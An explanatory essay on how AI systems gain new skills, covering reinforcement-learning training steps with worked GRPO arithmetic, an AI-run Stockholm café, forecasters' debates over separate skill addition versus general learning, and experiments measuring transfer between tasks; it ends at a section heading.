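# Adding skills one at a time or learning in general: what limits how AI systems gain new abilities

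## How an AI system is given a new skill

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Their abilities are uneven. A model may solve hard mathematical problems but mismanage the stock orders for a small café. Here, a skill means the ability to do one kind of task reliably, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet or running a restaurant. When a system lacks a skill, its developer can train the model further, or can supply tools and written instructions without changing the model. People who forecast AI progress disagree about how quickly and cheaply developers, or the AI systems themselves, can fill such gaps. Much of that disagreement is about how training works.

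### From reading to practice

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. For any text, the weights determine a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely, and its stages differ mainly in what determines which continuations are made more likely.

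In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm runs the model over a very large collection of existing documents and raises the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. The model learns whatever skills the documents cover, without anyone selecting them one by one. It picks up a good deal of accounting, for example, because the collection contains a lot of writing about accounting. But documents tend to record the results of work better than the steps that produced them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of a developer who may have plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how they were built.

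Supervised fine-tuning adds a missing skill directly. People who can do the task write worked examples, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in those examples. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and a second model, fitted to their choices, provides the scores for further training. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates both stages to about 2022 and describes them, together with pretraining, as the standard recipe at every major laboratory until the start of 2025.

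The newest major stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematical problem or writes a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations, although nobody had written this into the training examples. He also attributes most of the progress of 2025 to this stage. He says laboratories used computing power intended for pretraining on reinforcement learning instead, producing models of similar size with much longer reinforcement-learning runs. This is an informed observer's interpretation of the year, and he offers no measurements to support it.

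Training has since gained more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of the same name, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer documents, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Midtraining uses the same algorithm as pretraining but on more specialised data, which is why Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls it a bridge to the later stages. The later stages, whether they use examples or reinforcement learning, are called post-training, and a developer adding one particular skill usually does much of the work there.

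### One step of reinforcement learning, with numbers

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe three parts of the training setup. A practice environment is the set of actions the model can take, together with the software they act on. A task is a written objective inside that environment. A grader, which may be a test, a rubric or another model, scores the attempt. In one of their examples, the environment is a clone of Excel, a task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the output with a reference solution. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks.

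Suppose the task is to turn a company's accounts into a five-year cash-flow forecast. The grader gives a score of 1 if the forecast matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The training system runs 64 attempts from the same starting file. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the attempts differ, and 4 of them pass.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, traces GRPO to the earlier DeepSeekMath paper and notes that it uses the group average instead of a separate model to estimate how good each attempt was.

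- The mean score is 4 ÷ 64 = 0.0625.
- The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around that mean. Four scores lie 0.9375 above it and sixty lie 0.0625 below it. The average of the squared distances is 0.0586, and its square root is 0.242.
- The advantage of an attempt is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each pass gets (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about +3.87. Each failure gets (0 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about −0.26.

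These figures follow *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the sum of the squared distances by 64, the number of attempts. Some software divides by 63 instead, which would make the first advantage 3.84, but the difference doesn't matter in a group this large.

The algorithm now changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens in each passing attempt, with a strength of 3.87, and to lower the probability of those in each failing attempt, with a strength of 0.26. The four increases and the sixty decreases balance, with each side totalling about 15.5. Two limits keep the step small. The formula in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) includes a cap beyond which making a good attempt still more probable brings no further benefit. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* includes a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference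 copy of the model.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the four successful attempts included a pointless detour through the wrong worksheet, that detour becomes more probable too. Likewise, if a failed attempt went wrong only in its last formula, the sound steps before it become less probable. These errors average out only over many attempts and many tasks, so a single training update like this one leaves the model very slightly better at forecasts and still far from reliable.

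How strongly a pass or a failure counts depends on how rare it is:

| Passes out of 64 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.124 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 0.984 | 0.124 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, every attempt earns the same score, so none is above or below the mean and there is nothing to learn from. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard software sets the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this case by running a small mathematics model 512 times on each problem in a standard collection, then training it only on 190 problems that it had either always solved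 or never solved. The advantages vanished, confirming what the algebra already guarantees, and what remained of each update came mostly from the penalty for drift.

A task the model rarely passes causes nearly the same trouble as one it never passes. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, about 27% of groups of 64 attempts will contain no pass. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 94% of groups will contain none. This arithmetic fits the rules of thumb that Barber and Denain collected. Several of their interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

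Whether a group is blank depends on the task, the grader and the model's current ability. A grader that awards partial credit, say for a correct revenue line in a forecast that is otherwise wrong, can score 64 failed attempts differently. Training on easier tasks can also improve the model until it occasionally passes the hard one, which is why some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed like to mix tasks of very different difficulty. Alternatively, the developer can go back to worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good record of the task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in quality, so examples suit a skill that experts can easily demonstrate but that no one can grade reliably. Laboratories also save successful attempts from reinforcement learning and use them as examples in other training.

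### Instructions and tools

A developer can also extend what a system does without changing its weights, by giving the model tools or written instructions. Tools are programs the model can operate, such as a spreadsheet, a search engine or an email account. Written instructions are text the developer gives the model at the start of a session. Researchers call what a model picks up from such material in-context learning. A staff handbook added in the morning can affect the work that afternoon. But the material has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Text that drops out of the window has no further effect unless a person or program puts it back. A change in the weights, by contrast, carries over into every later session and every copy of the model.

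A café in Stockholm illustrates this second route. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of the business. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, the company gave the agent a budget of $21,000, the power to hire staff and order goods, and brief instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the operational details. Landymore mentions no special training for café work. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it ordered too much bread, while on others it failed to order any in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the likely cause was that the agent acted as if an old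 order had never existed once the record of it fell out of the context window, but she had not tested this.

### Two example skills

A financial model is a spreadsheet that projects a company's revenue, costs, debt and cash from stated assumptions, so that an analyst can change an assumption, such as an interest rate, and see how it affects the value of a deal. The task is replayable because everything about it fits in a file, so a training system can restore the file to its starting state and run 64 attempts side by side. A program can check whether the balance sheet balances, but deciding whether a growth assumption is sensible takes judgement.

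Developers are already working on this skill. In October 2025, OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building such models, according to internal documents and an unnamed source cited in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Each contractor wrote a prompt in simple terms and built the matching model in Excel, usually one a week. The contractor then corrected it in response to a reviewer's comments, and the work went into OpenAI's systems. The models had to follow the industry's layout conventions, down to margin widths and italics for percentages. El Chmouri does not say what happened to the files afterwards. Forethought treats them as demonstrations for the AI to imitate, but a finished and reviewed spreadsheet could equally serve as the reference solution for a grader.

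Running a restaurant is a different sort of job, which includes hiring, buying, pricing, planning a menu and keeping regular customers happy. The results of most of these decisions appear weeks or months later, mixed up with the effects of weather and season, and nobody can try 64 menus under identical conditions. The nearest real case is the AI-run café in Stockholm, though its AI has an easier job because people still make the coffee and serve the customers, as Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human*. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, a gap that Andon Labs hoped was due to set-up costs. Half a year later it still made no profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the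 café took in. These results don't show whether the cause was poor management, a poor location or the cost of running the model.

Much of the work also depends on local knowledge. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. General training could teach a system how eggs behave in ovens, but the system can learn that this kitchen has no stove only from the people there or from a record they keep. Other parts of the job, such as drawing up a rota or comparing suppliers' prices, can be done entirely on a computer.

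### What a new skill may need

Some gaps close with a paragraph of instructions. A skill that takes training may need up to four things.

Adding a skill to an AI system requires data that cover the skill, in the form of worked examples, practice tasks or records of real work, which the developer may have to buy. It may also require a grader whose score rises only when the work gets better. Training compute is the processor time for the system's attempts and the updates that follow them, and attempts at a long spreadsheet task use much more of it than the same number of attempts at a sum. The new skill must also be integrated with the model's existing ones, so that the system uses it when a job calls for it and does not lose old skills, a loss that researchers call forgetting.

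## The two positions and what each assumes

Data, graders, compute and integration all take time and money. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over supplying them, so that a missing skill will delay a system only briefly. They expect progress through separate skill addition, which gives a system one missing skill through data, practice or tools made for that skill. Others think these limits will remain until someone finds a better method of general learning, one that lets a system pick up many different skills without training material built for each. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued about this in the comments under *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes's (2025) post on the forum LessWrong.

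### Greenblatt and Byrnes on running a restaurant

The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do by itself what capable people can do. Byrnes contrasts three views of how AI might enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of research and development (R&D) to fit it to the task. People who expect language models to grow into AGI think AIs will do this R&D instead. Byrnes thinks that eventually nobody will have to do it. He points out that billions of people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how. Someone using a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets better at it within a few hours, without an R&D project, and he expects a future AI to do the same.

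Greenblatt saw no important distinction between a general algorithm for learning during use and reinforcement learning in practice environments that other AIs have built. Either way, he wrote, some process produces an AI that can do the task, and he thought the choice mattered little as long as that process was quick and cheap. He added that people also go to school or work out how to learn a skill, and that an AI might likewise design its own training.

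Byrnes answered with the example of a restaurant. Someone who expects language models to become AGI, he wrote, would probably propose collecting a giant set of emails and files from successful restaurateurs and fine-tuning a model on them, or building a "Sim Restaurant" for reinforcement learning. No human restaurant owner has ever done either. The data are often slow or expensive to gather, and sometimes don't exist, whereas a learner like a person would work out how to do the job without them. This objection is stronger for running a restaurant than for building a financial model, because OpenAI could pay former bankers to build one spreadsheet after another, but few restaurateurs write down why they dropped a dish or kept a difficult cook.

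Greenblatt replied that the difference was real but doubted that it would much affect the speed of AI progress. He argued that people would also benefit from building their own training data for hard tasks, especially if they could learn something once and use it across many copies of themselves, as an AI can. He thought running a restaurant was easy enough that an AGI would probably need no special training, although training might still improve its work enough to be worthwhile.

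In his comments about restaurants, Greenblatt assumes an AI that already learns well enough to manage without having skills added separately, so he is not really defending that approach. He expects a mixture of the two routes when AI becomes able to do all of AI research. He also expects smarter systems to match people without special training on tasks where people need none. Part of his disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about whether today's methods lead to an AI that can learn this well.

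Byrnes also conceded that if the R&D were always possible, and about as quick and cheap as learning by a speeded-up human, its exact nature would matter little for the pace of progress. So both accept that the two routes differ, and that the difference would matter little under those conditions. They still disagree about how often building the training will be that quick and cheap. Neither gave figures, and the answer surely varies from skill to skill.

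They also disagreed about sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Greenblatt suggested that people's expectations about it might be the real source of disagreement. Byrnes thought the term often misleads, because people regularly do things that nobody has done before, and so have no samples to learn from. Greenblatt replied that one can still loosely compare how well an AI and a person learn from the same data. The comparison works for parts of the restaurant job, such as how many weeks of sales figures each would need before ordering the right amount of bread. It helps less with deciding to open the first restaurant of its kind in a town.

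### Is there a better learner to find?

Byrnes believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain, without modification, invented farming, computers and rockets, so evolution can't have supplied a separate mechanism for each.

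This is a good argument that general learning is possible, but it doesn't show that language models can't acquire it. Byrnes believes they can't, but says he won't argue for that in the post. His numbers are also guesses. Once a new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further R&D to reach superintelligence, by which he means working things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He thinks training an AI to human level will need about one consumer gaming graphics card. He suggests, with little confidence, that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

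One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* objected that most gains seem to come from scale, since several rival designs now match the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but don't substantially beat it. Another replied that these designs might all share a bottleneck because they share an overall approach. A third doubted that a better method would turn up within 5 or 10 years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. But another estimated that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human lifetime costs $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years, so many more people could afford experiments on that scale.

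The better learner may itself be partly a language model. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer and expected AGI to be a language model with extra parts. Such a system could start work with all the skills its developers had trained into it and still learn on the job.

### Patel's dilemma

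In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, presents the case for general learning as a dilemma (Patel, 2025). He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. By AGI he means something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He therefore finds it odd that some people expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about the growth of reinforcement learning.

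Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need another training project. He says human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such a project for every small part of their job.

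The dilemma is weaker than the example. A skill can be worth training even if models will later be able to learn it on their own, since a model that builds good spreadsheets can earn money until then. Patel expects that wait to be long. He predicted that some laboratory would probably release a form of continual learning (learning during use that lasts beyond the session) within a year, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He also accepts that it makes sense to build in common skills such as using a browser, because every copy of the model can share them.

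To conclude that AGI is far off, Patel also has to assume that built-in skills can't lead to a general learner. Developers could, however, train a model in the skills of an AI researcher, and many copies of it could then look for a better learning algorithm. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic learning abilities will solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. But inventing a learning algorithm is a different ability from having one. Much of the work is writing code and running experiments, which developers can train a model to do, and one can test each candidate algorithm by measuring how quickly a small model learns with it.

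The harder part is having the right idea to test. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new method only in the way software libraries and search engines help now. He is not sure he would care if the models found it by themselves, because his main concern is what happens afterwards.

Patel also argues against this route that laboratories wouldn't pay to teach models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill not needed to automate AI research, unless they expected the models to keep generalising poorly. This inference is too strong, because a laboratory that hoped to automate research in three years would still want banks and consultancies as customers until then. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, likens the spending to the era of expert systems, when developers paid specialists to turn their thinking into programs. He takes it as a sign that models still lack the core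 of learning an AGI needs, but says it moved his expected date for AGI only slightly later. A shift of about that size seems right.

Built-in skills might also lead to general learning more directly, if practice on enough different tasks makes a model better at learning new ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a precedent. It was trained only to predict text, but as Patel himself notes, it turned out to be remarkably good at in-context learning. If practice environments have a similar effect, then without further training, models trained in many of them should pick up an unfamiliar task faster than models trained in few. Patel offers no evidence on whether they do, but if they didn't, his case that AGI needs something else would be much stronger.

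None of this solves the problem of the biologist's slides. Patel says that jobs involve a hundred things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and that these vary from person to person and even from day to day. An AI lab can't build in the skills for all of them beforehand, however cheap each skill is to add.

### Earlier versions of the dispute

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a similar question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). After the live debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics. If these general insights are very powerful, one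 team's AI might learn so much faster than everyone else that within weeks it would know more than the rest of the world combined.

By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky believed in such insights partly because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and because humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson thought culture could explain this dominance, because language let people accumulate one another's discoveries. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He concluded that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to a vast stock of mental content and to computing power. Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, who had decided after building an AI program called Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because a system that knows more can learn faster. Hanson admitted that Lenat's next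 system, Cyc, had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast.

Large language models support part of each view. They needed enormous amounts of content and computing power, as Hanson would have expected. But they learned most of that content through a single method, and nobody had to assemble it topic by topic.

Hanson thought it very unlikely that one team could take over the world within weeks, because so much of what an AI needs is separate content. Greenblatt is much less worried about delay because he expects AIs to add that content. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already developed a version of that idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation and the development of new services. AI tools would interpret a client's request, suggest ways to meet it, build and test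 a system, then monitor and upgrade it. He argued that advances in AI will speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research not yet automated, and will therefore speed up AI research.

That argument does not cover how fast a particular skill will arrive, or what happens when there are no data for it. Drexler also expected that basic innovations and the choice of what an automated search should look through would depend on human insight "for some time to come". *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later restatement of his model, applies it to language models and again treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

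Drexler warned against taking human learning as the pattern for AI. A person learns from personal experience, but a developer can pool the experience of many machines, as when a central system learns from the millions of miles that a fleet of self-driving cars covers in a day. He added that a perfectly general learning algorithm would make any given competence possible but not guarantee it, because time, information and resources are limited. Byrnes would agree with at least some of this, since even his general learner needs some time and resources to learn each new skill, though he expects it to need very little. He imagines asking a future superintelligence about cryptocurrency, finding that it knows nothing about the subject, and waiting a day while it does the equivalent of months or years of human study.

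In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, taking into account what a system already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise to the new task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes and discusses this definition. ARC Prize, which also defines AGI by learning efficiency, explains that skill alone is a poor measure because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises.

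By Chollet's standard, a model that learned to build spreadsheets from the work of a hundred bankers may be no more intelligent than before, though a bank that uses it will care more about whether the spreadsheets are right. *On a measure of intelligence* takes a middle position, accepting efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubting that intelligence consists only of that. For forecasting, Chollet's idea is most useful as a reason to ask how much data and practice went into a new skill. A high score reached after training on thousands of purpose-built tasks is much weaker evidence that the model will learn the next skill easily than the same score reached after a few examples.

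### What would have to be true

Both positions rest on assumptions that can hold for one skill and fail for another.

| Assumption | Separate skill addition | Better general learner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can specify the skill, grade attempts at it and supply data | Needs this for each skill | Needs some feedback, but no material built in advance |
| Training on the skill works, in real jobs as well as in practice | Needs this for each skill | Needs one method that works for many skills |
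| Other skills survive the training | Needs this | Needs this too, if its learning changes the model |
| AI systems can run the process | Needs this to be fast; people can do it more slowly | Needs this only if AIs are to invent the learner |
| Skills are separable and not too many | Needs this | Does not need this |
| Someone can find a much better learning method | Does not need this | Needs this |

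Byrnes's restaurant example challenges the assumption about data and grading. Patel later recast that assumption as a question of whether a task is replayable, and Forethought's essay disputes that data shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion. Patel's biologist example challenges the assumption that skills are few enough to add one by one. If nobody can grade a skill, that skill stays missing while others improve, but if training tends to damage existing skills, every addition becomes harder.

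Greenblatt and Byrnes agreed that cost decides how much the difference matters, but neither wrote the cost down. The following formula is only bookkeeping, and comes from neither of them:

**Cost of the missing skills = sum of (data + grading + compute + integration) for each skill that transfer does not supply**

Transfer is improvement on one task that results from training on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job requires 200 skills and that adding each one costs $1 million. If transfer from earlier training supplies 90% of them, the remaining 20 cost $20 million. At 99% the cost is $2 million, and at 50% it is $100 million. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the cost of adding a skill but disagree widely about the cost of automating the job, because they expect different amounts of transfer.

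The cost of a skill per user also depends on how many users share it. If 10,000 firms use the same $1 million spreadsheet skill, it costs each of them $100. But if 10,000 laboratories each need their own way of recognising macrophages, at $5,000 each, the total is $50 million, and much of the work may be finding out what each laboratory does.

Developers can work on several skills at once, so time doesn't add up the way cost does. If the skills don't depend on one another and the results fit together in one system, the wait is as long as the slowest skill takes. More money can pay for more spreadsheets by next month, but it can't make a restaurant's summer season pass any sooner. If no one can build a usable grader or obtain the data for a skill at any price, no finite budget covers the full set, and that skill stays missing unless transfer or a better learner supplies it.

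Building a general learner first requires finding a method, and nobody knows how much work that will take. After that, the learner needs only enough experience and computation to pick up each skill. This approach is most useful where skills are numerous, specific to one workplace or hard to grade, as many restaurant skills are. Building a financial model is closer to the cases that suit adding skills one at a time, because thousands of firms want much the same thing and a program can check at least part of the result.

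## Does training on other tasks already supply the skill?

Training on other tasks may supply a missing skill, so a developer may not have to add it separately. The cost formula above doesn't need to include skills gained this way. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes this as the big research bet at the AI laboratories. They hope that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied practice environments will make them general problem-solvers, able to make progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. Such a model could run a restaurant without anyone first building a "Sim Restaurant" to train it in.

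Optimists about the bet can point to language research, where developers solved problems that had seemed fundamental by training large enough models. But those models learned from text on almost everything, whereas a practice environment covers only what someone has built into it. Patel calls the outcome an open empirical question. Some of his doubt comes from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since handling a lot of text is only one of the things that make a long project hard.

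### Measuring transfer

One can put a number on transfer by comparing indirect training with direct training:

**Transfer from A to B = gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from training on B**

Suppose a model passes 20% of a set of spreadsheet tasks. Training it on coding tasks raises this to 26%, while training the original model on spreadsheet tasks raises it to 50%. Transfer from coding to spreadsheets is the first gain divided by the second, or 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that coding training helped as much as spreadsheet training, and a negative ratio would mean that it lowered the spreadsheet score. The comparison is fair only if both runs start from the same model and use similar amounts of training. The ratio is also unreliable when spreadsheet training brings little or no gain, because the denominator is then close to zero.

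How many skills a developer must still add depends on how transfer is spread across the skills, not only on the average ratio. In the invented job with 200 skills, suppose a skill is good enough once it has 80% of the gain that direct training would bring. If transfer is 0.2 for every skill, the developer has to work on all 200. If transfer is 1 for 40 of the skills and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but the developer has to work on only 160.

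Even weak transfer can reduce the remaining work. If it raises the pass rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 3%, the share of 64-attempt groups with no passes falls from 94% to 14%. Reinforcement learning can then start without the worked examples the task would otherwise have needed first.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems from a single subject each. The subjects were mathematics, science, logic (puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth) and a collection of 36 other puzzle types. They tested each copy in all four subjects. Their reported gains give these transfer ratios:

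| Trained on | Tested on mathematics | Tested on science | Tested on logic | Tested on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |
| *Gain from direct training, in points* | *25.7* | *27.3* | *76.6* | *26.7* |

Almost any training improved mathematics, but only logic training improved logic much. The copy that practised logic reached 98% on the logic test, while the others finished between 26% and 33%. Training on mathematics also helped other skills much less than training on those skills helped mathematics. This fits what the founder of a company that builds practice environments told Barber and Denain, which is that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

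Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, so training on almost any task brought out mathematical ability the model already had. The data probably included far fewer logic puzzles. If this explanation is right, a high ratio reflects the model's pretraining as much as the later training that seemed to cause the gain.

The science scores are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the right form. The test was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that normally come with four possible answers, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which suggests that the grader couldn't read many of its answers. After mathematics training it scored 20%, still below the guessing rate.

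Formatting is a less likely explanation for the result in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), in which a model with 7 billion weights practised only on puzzles, with no mathematics in its post-training. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts on OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 16% to 36%. This is strong transfer, although solving a problem once in 32 attempts is far from solving it reliably. Even occasional correct solutions, however, would give reinforcement learning something to reward.

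In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide across six subjects, using models of 7 and 32 billion weights. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables unless they were trained on those subjects directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped more on easier tests than on harder ones.

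The result for tables is the most relevant to financial modelling. Cheng and colleagues trained their final models on two collections of table questions, including HiTab. On HiTab's test questions, the smaller model scored 74%, against 50–54% for three rivals whose developers had concentrated on mathematics or science. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports and was not among the training collections, the same model scored 35% and the rivals 34–38%. Training on some kinds of table questions therefore seems to have helped little with another kind, and building a whole financial model differs even more from the training questions. A developer with a model of this size will probably need training tasks made for financial modelling.

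### Moving between practice environments

Operating software is harder than answering a question because the model also has to learn which actions are available and what they do. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between five such settings: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained in one setting at a time and tested in all five. Its score rose by an average of 41 points in the setting where it had trained and by 3.4 points in the other four, an overall ratio of about 0.08.

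That average includes large gains and large losses. Practice with the search engine raised the shop score from 29% to 47%, a ratio of 0.32, because the model learned to search for the key details of a product instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in the grid world cut the shop score to 10%, a ratio of −0.32. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

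Transfer was much better within a setting. Practising only on a setting's easy tasks gave the model between 64% and 94% of the improvement on hard tasks that it got from practising on the hard tasks themselves. How much transfer we find therefore depends on how finely we divide skills. A model that has learned to build simple forecasts in a spreadsheet program may need little extra practice to build harder ones in the same program, but a lot to manage a restaurant's booking system.

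Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, saw a less favourable pattern in early experiments at Meta, where scores in unseen environments fell as training raised scores in the practice environment. They then looked for the kind of practice environment that reduced those scores least, and found that a realistic one was not necessarily best. For tasks in a simulated science laboratory, practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, was better preparation than practice in a simulated household, even though the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones.

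Liu and colleagues found that skills transferred better from environments that give the model a lot of information to sort through and require long plans. Comparing four environments isn't enough to establish this, but the researchers also added irrelevant details to what the model saw in training, without changing the task, and this improved its results on other tasks. The finding is encouraging for the laboratories' bet because it means developers can design environments for transfer. It also means that training on a hundred realistic copies of office software might transfer less than their number and realism would suggest.

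### Skills that depend on judgement

Running a restaurant has more in common with professional judgement than with mathematics or grid puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included tests of law, finance and medicine. It first compared 18 publicly available models with the versions they were trained from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely between models. Of two models trained with the same method, the one with 7 billion weights lost 23 points outside its training subject, while the one with 14 billion gained 24.

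Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-based reasoning. Mathematics training helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge-based tests. Training on knowledge-based problems improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge-based tests. A transfer ratio for those tests wouldn't be meaningful, because the direct training failed.

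Results conflict even for subjects that seem closely related. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training often made models worse at coding, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. A forecaster should check a ratio measured on one model before applying it to another.

Nobody can yet calculate a ratio for restaurant management, because no one has published the gain from training a model directly on that job. The practical check is to give a current system all or part of the job and see what it can already do. If later models order bread more reliably than the agent at the Stockholm café did, even though no developer has trained them on stock control, transfer from other tasks is probably supplying the skill.

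All the models in these experiments are much smaller than the laboratories' leading systems, and none was trained in anywhere near thousands of environments. The results show that training on a few kinds of task often doesn't produce general ability, but they can't show whether training on a thousand kinds would.

Cheng and colleagues' results give limited evidence about the effect of variety. They tested their six-subject models on two general benchmarks held out of training, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveBench (a mixture of tasks). The smaller model scored slightly lower on both than its best rival, which was trained on fewer subjects. The larger one matched its best rival on IFEval and beat it by 5.5 points on LiveBench. Perhaps larger models benefit more from variety, but LiveBench includes mathematics and coding, so it doesn't test only unfamiliar tasks.

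### Why benchmark scores rise together

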